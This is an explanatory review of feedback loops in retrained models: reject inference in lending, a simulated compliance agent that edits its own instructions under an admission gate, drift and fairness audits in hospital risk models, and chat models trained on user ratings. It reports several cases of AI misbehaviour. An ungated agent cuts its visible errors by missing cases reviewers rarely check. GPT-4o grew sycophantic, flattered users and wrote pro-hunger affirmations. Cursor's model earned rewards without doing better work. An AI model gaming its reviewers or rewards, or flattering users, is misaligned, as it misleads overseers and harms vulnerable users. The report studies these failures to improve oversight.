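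Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had unusually good data for testing such methods because a lender had approved some loans at random. These loans represent all applicants, not only those the lender considered safe. Their own reject inference method outperformed the alternatives, but they conclude that the approach can improve lending models only modestly. They found that correcting how lenders evaluate models helped more. Profits were about 8% higher when a lender used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to approve.

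Evaluation on approved applicants needs correcting because they are the ones the lender considered least risky. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the borrowers defaulted. A model that predicted repayment for every borrower would be 95.8% accurate on this group without identifying a single default. That figure also would not measure the model's accuracy on the 5,780 applications the bank rejected.

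Repeated retraining makes accuracy even less informative. Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that reject inference can raise accuracy from one model version to the next while recall (the share of relevant cases that a model finds) falls sharply. In their tests, accuracy was highest without exploration, although exploration improved the quality of the rejections. A lender that chose its policy by accuracy would therefore never discover the loop.

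Group comparisons have the same weakness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a gap measured only among accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 100 of 1,000 from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. The repayment rates are equal, but if 30% of the rejected applicants in A and 75% of those in B would also have repaid, the lender approved 75% of the applicants who would repay in A and only about 12% in B.

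*Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) combines exploration with data on rejected applicants to address a weakness in the method of Kilbertus and colleagues. That method learns only from approved cases, and its policies vary so much that the same person can get a different decision after retraining, or if training starts from different random values.

The first part of the system learns to summarise each application in a few hidden features that contain as little information as possible about a sensitive characteristic such as gender. It can learn from every application, because this step does not require knowing who repaid. The second part uses these features to decide which applications to approve. Both parts keep learning as new applications and outcomes arrive.

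The table shows results on a public credit dataset over 200 rounds. Profit is per 100 applicants, with a repaid loan worth half a unit, and the approval gap is the difference in approval rates between men and women.

| Method | Profit | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| New method, all applications | 20.3 | 8.2 points |
| New method, ignoring rejected applicants after the start | 16.3 | 10.0 points |
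| Kilbertus and colleagues, with a fairness constraint | 19.4 | 10.2 points |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, without one | 20.4 | 10.8 points |

Ignoring the rejected applicants reduced the new method's profit by a fifth. The new method's advantage over the constrained version of the older method was only about as large as the usual variation between runs. The dataset also uses a credit score as its outcome rather than actual repayment.

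Rateike and colleagues assume that applicants do not change over time and that the lender can approve as many as it likes. They also assume that people in different groups have the same underlying potential, and that the lender has data on the sensitive characteristic, which privacy law may prevent it from using. Most importantly, their method still depends on exploration. Rejected applications help the system make better use of each outcome by showing what kinds of people apply, but they do not show who would have repaid.

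### Whether lenders should explore

The most obvious objection is cost. In the earlier example, if the model is right that the group's repayment rate is 60%, the lender loses 20 units on the 200 random loans. If the rate is actually 80%, the lender earns 160 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.7 = 20 units on them, and if the trial uncovers the error, lending to the next 10,000 applicants from the group earns another 1,000 units. On these figures, the trial is worthwhile if the chance that the model is this wrong exceeds about 2%.

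The trial is more expensive for a group far below the requirement. If 30% of borrowers repay, the lender loses 80 units on 200 loans and is also less likely to learn anything useful. It can limit the loss by making smaller loans, although people may repay a small loan and still default on a large one.

The harm to borrowers is a more serious objection, because the profit formula leaves it out. In the favourable case 40 of the 200 borrowers default, and in the unfavourable case 80 do. Those who default may face debt collection and find it harder to borrow again. Rateike and colleagues mention a warning that loans people cannot repay can worsen inequality. Their simulations and those of Kilbertus and colleagues measure only the decision-maker's benefit and the gaps between groups, so they do not show how much exploration harms borrowers.

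Refusing to explore also harms people. In the example, the lender turns away 8,000 creditworthy applicants, and the same thing happens with the next 10,000 applicants. The 20% default rate among borrowers approved at random is also lower than the 30% the lender tolerates elsewhere. The argument for exploration is therefore strong where an applicant could afford the loan but the model is uncertain. It is weak where the application shows that repayments would exceed the applicant's income, and consumer credit law may prohibit lending in that case anyway.

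The third objection is that two people with identical applications can get different answers. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that an applicant could reasonably contest a random refusal when the model expected repayment. Their semi-logistic policy avoids such refusals because chance can only turn a rejection into an approval. Similar applicants below the threshold can still get different answers, but those rejected are no worse off than under a fixed threshold, where the lender would have rejected them all. Approving every fiftieth applicant instead would be no fairer, because the outcome would depend on the order of arrival.

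A small programme of random approvals seems justified for modest loans, with a cap on total losses and a separate check that each borrower can afford the repayments. It is much harder to justify for large loans such as mortgages, where borrowers who default can lose their homes.

Random approvals are one way for providers of credit-scoring systems to meet the EU AI Act's duty to address feedback loops. But the bank that uses the system decides on loans and bears the losses, so the provider would need the bank's agreement to rely on random approvals.

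### A compliance agent that edits its own instructions

Lenders also check whether applicants have links to sanctions, corruption or other crime. Staff usually examine the cases the software flags, so they find the false alarms. They may examine only a few of the cases it clears, so a missed link can go unnoticed for years.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a credit pipeline, a series of AI agents that process loan applications. Reviewers examine all flagged cases and a random 5% of cleared ones. Suppose the agent makes 100 false alarms and misses 100 cases it should have flagged. The reviewers see all the false alarms but only about 5 of the misses, for a total of about 105 errors. If the agent then stops flagging anything and misses 1,100 cases, its total errors rise from 200 to 1,100, but the reviewers see only about 55.

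In the proposed design, the agent may change its instructions, how it uses tools and which checks it runs, but the weights of its language model stay fixed. Akhtyamov argues that a supervisor can review an edited instruction far more easily than new weights. The edit has a stated cause and a test result, and staff can undo it by restoring the old text. However, the agent cannot learn anything that instructions cannot express. Its behaviour may also change while its instructions stay the same if an outside company supplies and updates the language model.

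The simulated agent screens cases in which a name matches a list or a news report. It flags a case if the type of match counts and the person owns at least 25% of a company. After 70% of the 23,000 cases, the authorities reinterpret the rule by either raising the ownership threshold, excluding some types of match, or applying the threshold to the person's effective stake. For example, someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% in the second firm. The old check uses only the 60% and flags the case, but under the new rule the agent should clear it.

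All three changes make the old instructions produce too many false alarms. The software first tries small edits, such as a different threshold. If these fail three times in a row for the same kind of error, it tries replacing the whole check with another from a library.

### The admission gate

An edit takes effect only if it passes an admission gate, a test on past cases labelled under the new rule. Let r be the number of cases that the edit corrects and s the number that it newly gets wrong, counting only the kind of error that led to the proposal. Among n cases in which that error is possible, the improvement is g = (r − s) / n. The gate admits the edit if

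g − 1.96 × √((r + s)/n² − (r − s)²/n³) > 0

and if the edit turns no more than 0.5% of all previously correct answers into wrong ones. The first condition requires a statistically significant improvement. The second prevents the agent from reducing one kind of error by causing many of the other.

In one run, the software proposed to stop counting matches with official lists such as sanctions lists. Among 4,561 cases that the agent should have cleared, this edit corrected 287 false alarms and caused 4 new ones. The false alarm rate fell by 6.2 percentage points (interval 5.5 to 6.9), which met the first condition. But the gate rejected the edit because it would have made 864 of 6,696 previously correct answers (12.9%) wrong. After more failed attempts, the software proposed checking the effective stake. The gate admitted this edit because it cut the false alarm rate by 26.3 points and made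 0.31% of the previously correct answers wrong.

Across 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none increased the number of errors in a second set of past cases that the gate had not used. For comparison, Akhtyamov let the same software adopt any edit that reduced the visible errors in recent cases. It then adopted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

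The table shows average error rates in later cases, after the agent had adapted. The first figure in each cell is the false alarm rate and the second is the share of cases missed.

| Change in the rule | No adaptation | Adaptation without the gate | Adaptation with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold, medium change | 28.0% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| Fewer types of match, medium change | 36.9% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 79.7% | 2.0% / 1.8% |
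| Effective stake, medium change | 27.4% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 32.7% | 2.0% / 1.9% |
| Effective stake, large change | 34.5% / 1.8% | 2.1% / 48.0% | 18.1% / 1.8% |

Without the gate, false alarms fell to about 2% in every row. A team that monitored only false alarms would have considered all four adaptations successful, even where the agent missed most of the cases it should have flagged. In the first row, judging by visible errors did no harm because raising the threshold happened to be the right fix.

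Akhtyamov acknowledges that finding no harmful edits in the second set of past cases is weak evidence by itself. Both sets came from the same stream of cases and were labelled by the same rule, so an edit that passed on one would almost always pass on the other. The comparison with ungated adaptation and the results on later cases are more informative. The gate also tests each proposal separately, without the error budget that Feng and colleagues recommend for a long series of medical device updates.

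### Outdated labels and blocked repairs

The gate works only if the past cases have the right labels. When Akhtyamov kept the labels from before the rule change, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly correct. Suppose the ownership threshold rises from 25% to 40%. The agent should now clear someone with a 30% stake, but the old label is still "flag", so the gate counts the correct edit as a new mistake. This is concept drift, and a test set from before the change penalises any system that adapts to it.

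Staff therefore have to decide on the new rule, write it as a program, and use it to relabel the stored cases. The agent learns by itself how to follow the rule. If staff write the rule incorrectly, the agent will adapt to their mistake and still pass every test.

A lender could not relabel its old loan applications in this way. Facts on file can establish whether someone owns 24% of a company, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. To use a similar gate for credit scoring, the lender would first need outcomes from the full range of applicants, so it would again have to approve some at random.

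The gate can also block correct repairs. After the largest change to the effective-stake rule, the agent recovered in only 5 of 10 runs, and the gate rejected the exactly correct edit 24 times. The cause was random error. The simulated agent gives the opposite of its intended answer in 2% of cases, and an edit does not change which cases these are. If a correct edit changes the intended answer in 2,000 of 10,000 cases, the old agent was right by accident in about 40 of them, and the new agent is wrong by accident in the same 40. The old agent was right in about 7,880 cases in total, so the edit appears to spoil 0.51% of the correct answers, just above the limit.

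With a limit of 1%, the agent recovered in all ten runs and no harmful edit passed the gate. This does not show that 1% is safe. No harmful edit passed under the stricter limit either, so the experiment could not measure how much protection was lost by loosening it. Akhtyamov suggests adjusting the limit to the random error expected for each edit. Without this adjustment, large corrections, which are needed most after a major change in the law, are the most likely to fail. A provider could send them to a human reviewer.

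### How far the simulation applies to real lenders

Akhtyamov's single-author paper has not been peer reviewed, and all its data are synthetic. The experiment used no language model. The agent was a fixed rule with random errors, and the proposals came from a random search through a library of possible edits that contained the correct replacement from the start. The experiment therefore tests whether the gate can separate good edits from bad ones, but not whether a language model would find the good ones. A model that writes its own instructions could also propose edits with side effects that no list would contain. The simulation had no weights, so it could not compare fixed weights with changing ones.

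The design may have a legal advantage because a provider could describe the permitted edits and the gate in advance, as Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires for pre-determined changes. The Act's high-risk rules may not cover the simulated agent, because checking who owns a company is not obviously an assessment of a person's creditworthiness. US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI, so US lenders have no official template for controlling such changes.

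The simulation also did not measure fairness between groups, because the cases contained no data on characteristics such as ethnicity or sex. The gate's 0.5% limit applies to all past cases together, so an edit can make 33 of the 6,696 previously correct answers wrong and still pass. If all 33 were about one small group, for which the agent previously had 100 correct answers, the edit would make a third of those answers wrong. A separate limit for each group would block such an edit.

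## Hospital risk models: retraining and errors between patient groups

Hospitals usually know what happened to the patients they treated, whereas lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. But doctors act on a model's warnings, so the outcomes used to train later versions depend partly on earlier predictions. Patient groups also differ greatly in size, so an update that improves predictions on average can make them worse for a small group.

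A study of 1.7 million operations on US veterans found that model updates narrowed some gaps between patient groups, widened others and left some unchanged. In a simulation of intensive care, a model lost up to 39% of its specificity after one retraining on outcomes that its own warnings had changed. Several update methods can protect small groups, but checking whether they worked can take a year or more because few patients in a small group have the predicted outcome.

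### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs between groups. The term covers both bias caused by drift and gaps between groups that shrink.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for fairness drift in the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, be readmitted unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models on each quarter from 2014 to 2023, using 1,567,321 operations in total. About 1% of patients died, 2% developed pneumonia and 9% were readmitted. The models did not use race as an input.

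Davis and colleagues compared leaving the models unchanged with using software that monitored calibration for all patients together and recalibrated a model when its predictions had become less reliable. Over the ten years, the software recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The researchers then compared the models' accuracy, calibration, sensitivity and several other measures between Black and white patients and between women and men. The table shows how some of the gaps changed over time.

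| Model and gap | Unchanged model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Grew | Stayed near its initial size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Grew | Grew less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Grew | Grew, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, but wider than in the unchanged model in later years |

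The last row shows that a gap can shrink without the model improving for either group. The unchanged model's predictions stayed about as reliable for women but got worse for men, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration helped men more, which brought the gap back. Davis and colleagues think this is because the data contain ten times as many operations on men as on women.

The readmission model is the closest example of an update that improved overall performance but widened a gap between patient groups. Recalibration restored the model's overall accuracy and calibration to their initial levels or better. Calibration again improved more for men, and in later years the gap between the sexes tended to be larger than in the unchanged model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

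The same update also lowered the readmission model's sensitivity below its initial level, so it missed more of the patients who later returned to hospital. This is probably because readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%. An unchanged model would then tend to overestimate the risk. Correcting this moves some patients below the fixed alert threshold of 8.8%, including some who do return.

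Such misses barely lower accuracy when the outcome is rare, as in the earlier fraud detection example. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model's accuracy was 9 percentage points higher for women than for men because it raised fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower for women.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many gaps without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%. The only update they tried was recalibration. They ran the models on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions.

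### When warnings change the outcomes

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions, using the records of 130,000 patients from two US hospital systems. When treatment saves a patient whom the model correctly predicted would die without it, the record shows survival, which they call a label inversion.

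In the main experiment, the researchers divided the data from one hospital into ten periods. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, simulated its use in the next period, changed some of the outcomes and retrained it. After each update, they set the alert threshold so that the model still caught 90% of deaths. When 5% of its correct warnings saved the patient, one round of retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model raised many more false alarms. It also tended to underestimate patients' risk.

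Another assumption may partly explain why so few saved patients do such surprising damage. The simulation also let 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe die from neglect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model catches 90 of them and correctly rates 396 of the other 900 as safe. Treatment then saves about 4 of the 90, and neglect kills about 4 of the 396. The model now misses 14 deaths instead of 10. To catch 90% again, it has to flag about 4 of those 14. If the 14 are spread evenly among the unflagged patients, it must flag more than a quarter of that group, and specificity falls to about 31%. Without the deaths from neglect, the same calculation gives 42%.

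The averages over all rounds of retraining fit this explanation. Specificity was 0.60 when the model had no effect on patients, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings saved the patient, and 0.41 when 50% did. Going from 5% to 50% lowered specificity less than going from no effect to 5%, which probably also introduced neglect. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but the headline figure should not be read as the effect of successful treatment alone.

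Warnings from one model can also distort the training data for another. Warnings that prevent some kidney injuries also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed. When 5% of the kidney model's correct warnings were effective, a mortality model trained afterwards had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the version of the study Vaid and colleagues later published in a medical journal, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one round of retraining, and the later mortality model lost 8% to 15%.

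The researchers tried two remedies, but neither fully restored performance. One adds an input showing whether staff acted on an earlier prediction, and the other removes patients from the training data if staff acted on a prediction about them. Removing patients leaves fewer examples of serious illness, and the hospital needs a record of which warnings staff acted on. According to HealthDay (2023), the published study concluded that no updating approach works in every case.

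Vaid and colleagues reported no results by patient group, but if groups are treated differently, a retrained model could easily make more errors for one than for another. Suppose 40% of the high-risk patients in each of two groups would die without extra care. Warnings prevent half of these deaths in group A, where staff respond quickly, and none in group B. The recorded death rates are then 20% and 40%. If the inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to, a retrained model may estimate a risk of 20% for the high-risk patients in group A. With an alert threshold of 30%, those patients would lose the warnings that had halved their death rate.

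A feedback loop can also confirm a pessimistic prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a form of artificial lung support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance. The hospital refuses the treatment to such patients, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. Better equipment might by then have saved some of them, but the hospital's records include no treated cases that would show this.

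Vaid and colleagues point out that label inversion does not affect models that only describe a patient's present condition. For example, treatment given after an X-ray does not change whether the image showed pneumonia.

### Reports from working hospitals

Drift can make a deployed hospital model unusable. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that a hospital temporarily switched off after its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* describes two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one for readmission and one for suicide risk. The ratio of observed to expected outcomes drifted differently for each, so a hospital cannot assume that one maintenance schedule suits all its models.

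*P-WIN deployment* reports on a model that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. The model ran on live data for 90 days without showing its alerts to staff, so it could not influence the patients' outcomes. Only about one alert in 25 was correct. Some demographic groups had so few deteriorations that the fairness tests had little statistical power.

These reports cover drift and silent testing but do not measure how retraining affects patient groups. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining, because researchers focus on building new models.

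### Recalibration and full refitting

Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its predicted risks. A common version replaces a predicted risk p with

p′ = σ(a + b · ln(p / (1 − p)))

where σ is the function used earlier for approval chances. Changing a raises or lowers everyone's risk, and changing b spreads the risks out or pulls them together. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order, so recalibration cannot correct a model that ranks one group's patients badly.

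A single correction for all patients can also harm a group whose predictions were right. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% both for 900 majority patients and for 100 minority patients. Better treatment lowers the majority's actual risk to 8%, while the minority's stays at 10%. The overall rate is now 8.2%, and recalibration lowers the average prediction for both groups to that figure. The error for the majority shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.2, but the model now underestimates the minority's risk by 1.8 points.

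The hospital could recalibrate the model separately for each group if it knew each patient's group and had enough outcomes for each group. This makes the predicted risks more reliable but may not equalise the rates of missed cases or false alarms. If one group has proportionally fewer patients at very high risk, a smaller share of its ill patients may exceed a common threshold, even when the predictions are well calibrated.

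Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used synthetic data for 16 medical prediction tasks to compare recalibrating a model separately for each patient group with setting a separate alert threshold for each group. They measured the gaps between groups in sensitivity and in false positive rate, and used the larger of the two. Separate recalibration narrowed this gap in 19 of 48 runs, while separate thresholds narrowed it in all 48, by 28.5 points on average. However, with separate thresholds, two patients with the same predicted risk can get different care because they belong to different groups, and a hospital would need a medical and legal justification for that.

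Full refitting estimates all the parameters again, so the updated model can reflect that a symptom has become more important, or that it means something different in women and men. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found a small benefit from retraining over six years of emergency records. The AUC averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with half-yearly retraining and 0.892 with quarterly retraining, so retraining twice as often brought no further gain.

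Refitting is riskier than recalibration for a small patient group because it changes many parameters, and the group provides few examples for estimating them. Altered outcomes also affect a refitted model more, because it can learn to associate survival with the particular symptoms that used to prompt a warning.

### Replay, weight protection and old bias

Replay can give a small group more influence if the developer sets a quota for it. Suppose a new batch has 1,000 patients, 50 of them from a minority. If the developer adds 1,000 stored cases and takes 400 of them from the minority, the minority's share of the training data rises from 5% to 22.5%.

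The quota makes the model less likely to lose accuracy on the minority group. But if illness is more common in that group, the mixture contains too many ill patients, and the model may overestimate risk for everyone. The developer can correct this by giving the extra cases less weight when recalibrating. If the store holds only 100 minority patients, each appears four times, and the model may memorise them instead of learning a general pattern.

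Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), the penalty on changes to important parameters described earlier, does not need stored cases once the developer has calculated each parameter's importance. The importance F_i measures how sensitive the old model's predictions are to parameter i, averaged over the old cases. If 95% of those cases come from the majority, the average is

F_i = 0.95 · F_i(majority) + 0.05 · F_i(minority)

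Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) averages each parameter's importance over all patients. If the minority makes up 5% of them, a parameter that matters only for the minority gets a nineteenth of the protection given to an equally important one that matters only for the majority. EWC can therefore keep overall performance steady while the model loses accuracy for the minority. Averaging importance within each group, then weighting the groups equally, would remove this imbalance.

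Stronger protection has its own cost if the old model was biased. For a single parameter, the error on new data near its lowest point is roughly (H/2)(θ − θ_new)², where θ_new is the value that fits the new data best and H is how quickly the error grows away from it. With the EWC penalty, training settles at

θ = (H · θ_new + λF · θ*) / (H + λF)

Here θ* is the old value and λ is the strength of the protection. If λF is three times H, the result lies three quarters of the way from the new value to the old one. If the old value made the model underestimate a group's risk by 8 points and the new data would correct this completely, about 6 points of the error remain after the update.

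Replay preserves any bias in the old labels. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used US algorithm that gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients because it used the predicted cost of care as a stand-in for need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients. Replaying those cases would teach the model the same mistake, and a larger quota for Black patients would add more of the misleading labels. Developers have to correct the labels before replay can help.

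Both methods therefore suit cases where the old model treated a group well and the developer wants to preserve that treatment. There is little direct evidence for this use in hospitals, since neither the veterans' study nor the intensive care simulation tested replay quotas or EWC.

### Fairness constraints during an update

Instead of preserving old behaviour, a developer can set a limit on the gap between groups. Training then looks for the parameters with the lowest error that also satisfy, for example,

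|sensitivity_A(θ) − sensitivity_B(θ)| ≤ 3 points

*FairBatch (2020)* enforces such a goal by adjusting which examples go into each training batch. In tests on synthetic data, criminal records and census data, it narrowed the gaps about as much as existing methods did, with a smaller loss of accuracy. None of the data came from hospitals, and the results do not show how well a constraint holds up over repeated updates.

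If the only requirement is a limit on the gap in sensitivity between groups, a model can meet it by getting worse for one group. For example, if sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other, lowering the first to 82% meets the limit without helping either group. A minimum sensitivity for each group would prevent this. The minimum should be an absolute figure, because a rule that no group may do worse than under the previous version would allow that version's errors to continue.

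Constraints also depend on the recorded outcomes. If treatment has saved more patients in one group, a model that is equally sensitive to recorded outcomes across groups may not be equally sensitive to the underlying danger. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data can still violate it on new patients, especially if the group is small.

### How long it takes to measure a small group

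Suppose a hospital network uses a pneumonia model after surgery, and 20 patients from a minority develop pneumonia each month. The model is meant to catch 80% of these cases. The number of cases needed to estimate its sensitivity to within 5 points, with the usual 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

At 20 cases a month, this takes just over a year. One month's data give a margin of error of about 17.5 points either way, and a quarter's data about 10 points. Data from thousands of healthy patients from the same minority would not make the estimate more precise, because sensitivity is measured only on patients who become ill.

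Even a national health system can have too few cases to measure a model's errors precisely for one patient group. The veterans' data contain about 15,000 operations on women a year, which would mean about 150 deaths at the overall death rate of 1%, and the rate for women was lower. Measuring the mortality model's sensitivity for women to within 5 percentage points would therefore take at least 20 months. In the 2013 test data, the estimated gap in sensitivity between women and men was 9 percentage points, with an interval from 22 points in one direction to 21 in the other.

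If the network retrains the model monthly, its 246 cases from one year cover a dozen versions, and their average result may not describe any single version. Pooling data from several hospitals is faster, but it can hide a failure at one of them.

The network can compare two versions more precisely by running both on the same stored patient records. Suppose that, among 246 cases, the new version misses 20 that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed. Its sensitivity is 6.1 points lower, with a margin of about 3.9 points, so the decline is probably real. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 246 cases, the margin would be about 7 points and the same decline could be due to chance. Testing on stored records is a good check before release, provided those patients still resemble current ones.

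### Errors in fairness audits

Ceross and Zhu (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that even paired comparisons can mislead when the auditor looks only at the size of a gap. In one of their examples, the original model has a sensitivity of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one and 55% in the other, so the update widens the gap from 0 to 5 points. In each period the audit uses 500 cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger. Chance makes the original model's measured sensitivity differ slightly between the groups, and because the auditor ignores the direction of these differences, they do not cancel out. The original gap appears to be about 2 points on average, so the update seems to have added only 3.

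Averaging ten such periods makes the estimate more stable but doesn't remove this bias. After this averaging, 95% intervals calculated by a standard method included the true increase of 5 points in only 12% of 2,000 simulated audits. Another method did better in that example. In simulated histories where the groups drifted differently, switching to it raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 in 2,000 audits, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Of those 43 wrong conclusions, 13 were that the gap had shrunk.

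Ceross and Zhu recommend deciding in advance how large a change must be to matter, and reporting each group's results as well as the gap between groups. In their illustration with US employment data, updating the model narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted the records to represent the population, updating widened the gap.

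### Monthly checks without constant false alarms

If staff test the model's sensitivity for the minority group every month at the 5% level, they have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming independent tests. They could wait for the full year's data, but a serious failure would then continue for months. Sequential tests let them check as often as they like while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm under control.

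One such test is designed to detect a rise to 35% in the miss rate of a model expected to miss no more than 20% of cases. Staff start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75 after every case the model misses and by 0.65 / 0.80 ≈ 0.81 after every case it catches. If the true miss rate is 20% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often staff check it.

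If the miss rate is 35% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 50 cases on average, or two and a half months. A test designed to detect a smaller rise, to 25%, needs about 400 cases, or 20 months of data. Frequent checks therefore help find severe failures early, but they cannot make up for the shortage of cases when the decline is small.

A long good period can also delay the alarm. After a year with a 20% miss rate, the score in the first test has typically fallen to a few millionths, and it would take about 13 months of bad results to recover. A related method, CUSUM, prevents this by keeping the score at 1 or above. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, so staff choose how rare they should be. With the alarm set at a score of 1,000, false alarms come on average at least 1,000 cases apart, or about four years, and a rise in the miss rate to 35% takes about six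 months to detect.

Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM on gaps between patient groups. Missed changes and false alarms depended far more on the simulated population than on the disease. They conclude that an alarm threshold tuned on one population does not transfer to another, so each hospital would have to set its own.

### Late outcomes and successful treatment

All these tests need outcomes, which are known only later. If a model predicts pneumonia within 30 days, staff cannot judge a patient's prediction until the patient falls ill or the 30 days end. If they count cases as soon as they occur, the cases from the latest month will mainly be patients who became ill quickly. These may be the easiest to predict, which would make the model look better than it is. It is safer to wait until all patients from a month have completed the 30 days. Davis and colleagues left out operations from the last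 quarter of 2023 for this reason.

Successful treatment distorts the figures in a different way. Suppose 50 patients in a group would develop pneumonia without extra care, and the model flags 40 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Staff prevent half of the 40 cases. The records now contain 20 flagged and 10 missed cases, so the measured sensitivity is 67%. The apparent miss rate rises from 20% to 33%, so the successful treatment would probably cause the sequential test to raise an alarm. The model would look better in a group where care was less effective.

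Hospitals can reduce this problem by recording whether staff saw a warning, what they did and when. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend models that estimate a patient's risk under a given treatment, such as the risk of pneumonia with and without early physiotherapy. These models need data from randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

A trial that randomly assigns hospitals or wards to use the model would measure its effect on patients most directly. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Running one for every update is therefore impractical. A hospital could instead run a trial when it introduces a model and rely on paired tests and group monitoring for later versions. It would also need rules, agreed in advance, for when a group's results are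 bad enough to switch the model off.

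## Chat and coding models trained on live user feedback

Chat services and coding tools get feedback within seconds or hours, because users rate an answer, complain about it or delete the code it contains. A hospital may wait a month or more to find out whether a prediction was right, so developers of chat and coding tools can retrain their models far more often than a hospital could. But this feedback measures whether users approved of an answer, which is only a partial indication of whether the answer was good for them.

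In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, because the new version agreed with users too readily. In experiments with simulated users, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in 2% of the users while treating the rest well. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new model weights every few hours and has reported two ways its model earned rewards without doing better work.

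### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates models like GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT at the time, partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) had attributed the problem to too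 much focus on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, but OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI found that the new version not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

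### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on stored questions, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

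OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. But ratings had also been part of the training, and if a model has learned to win approval through flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval.

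The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were also concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and chose to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

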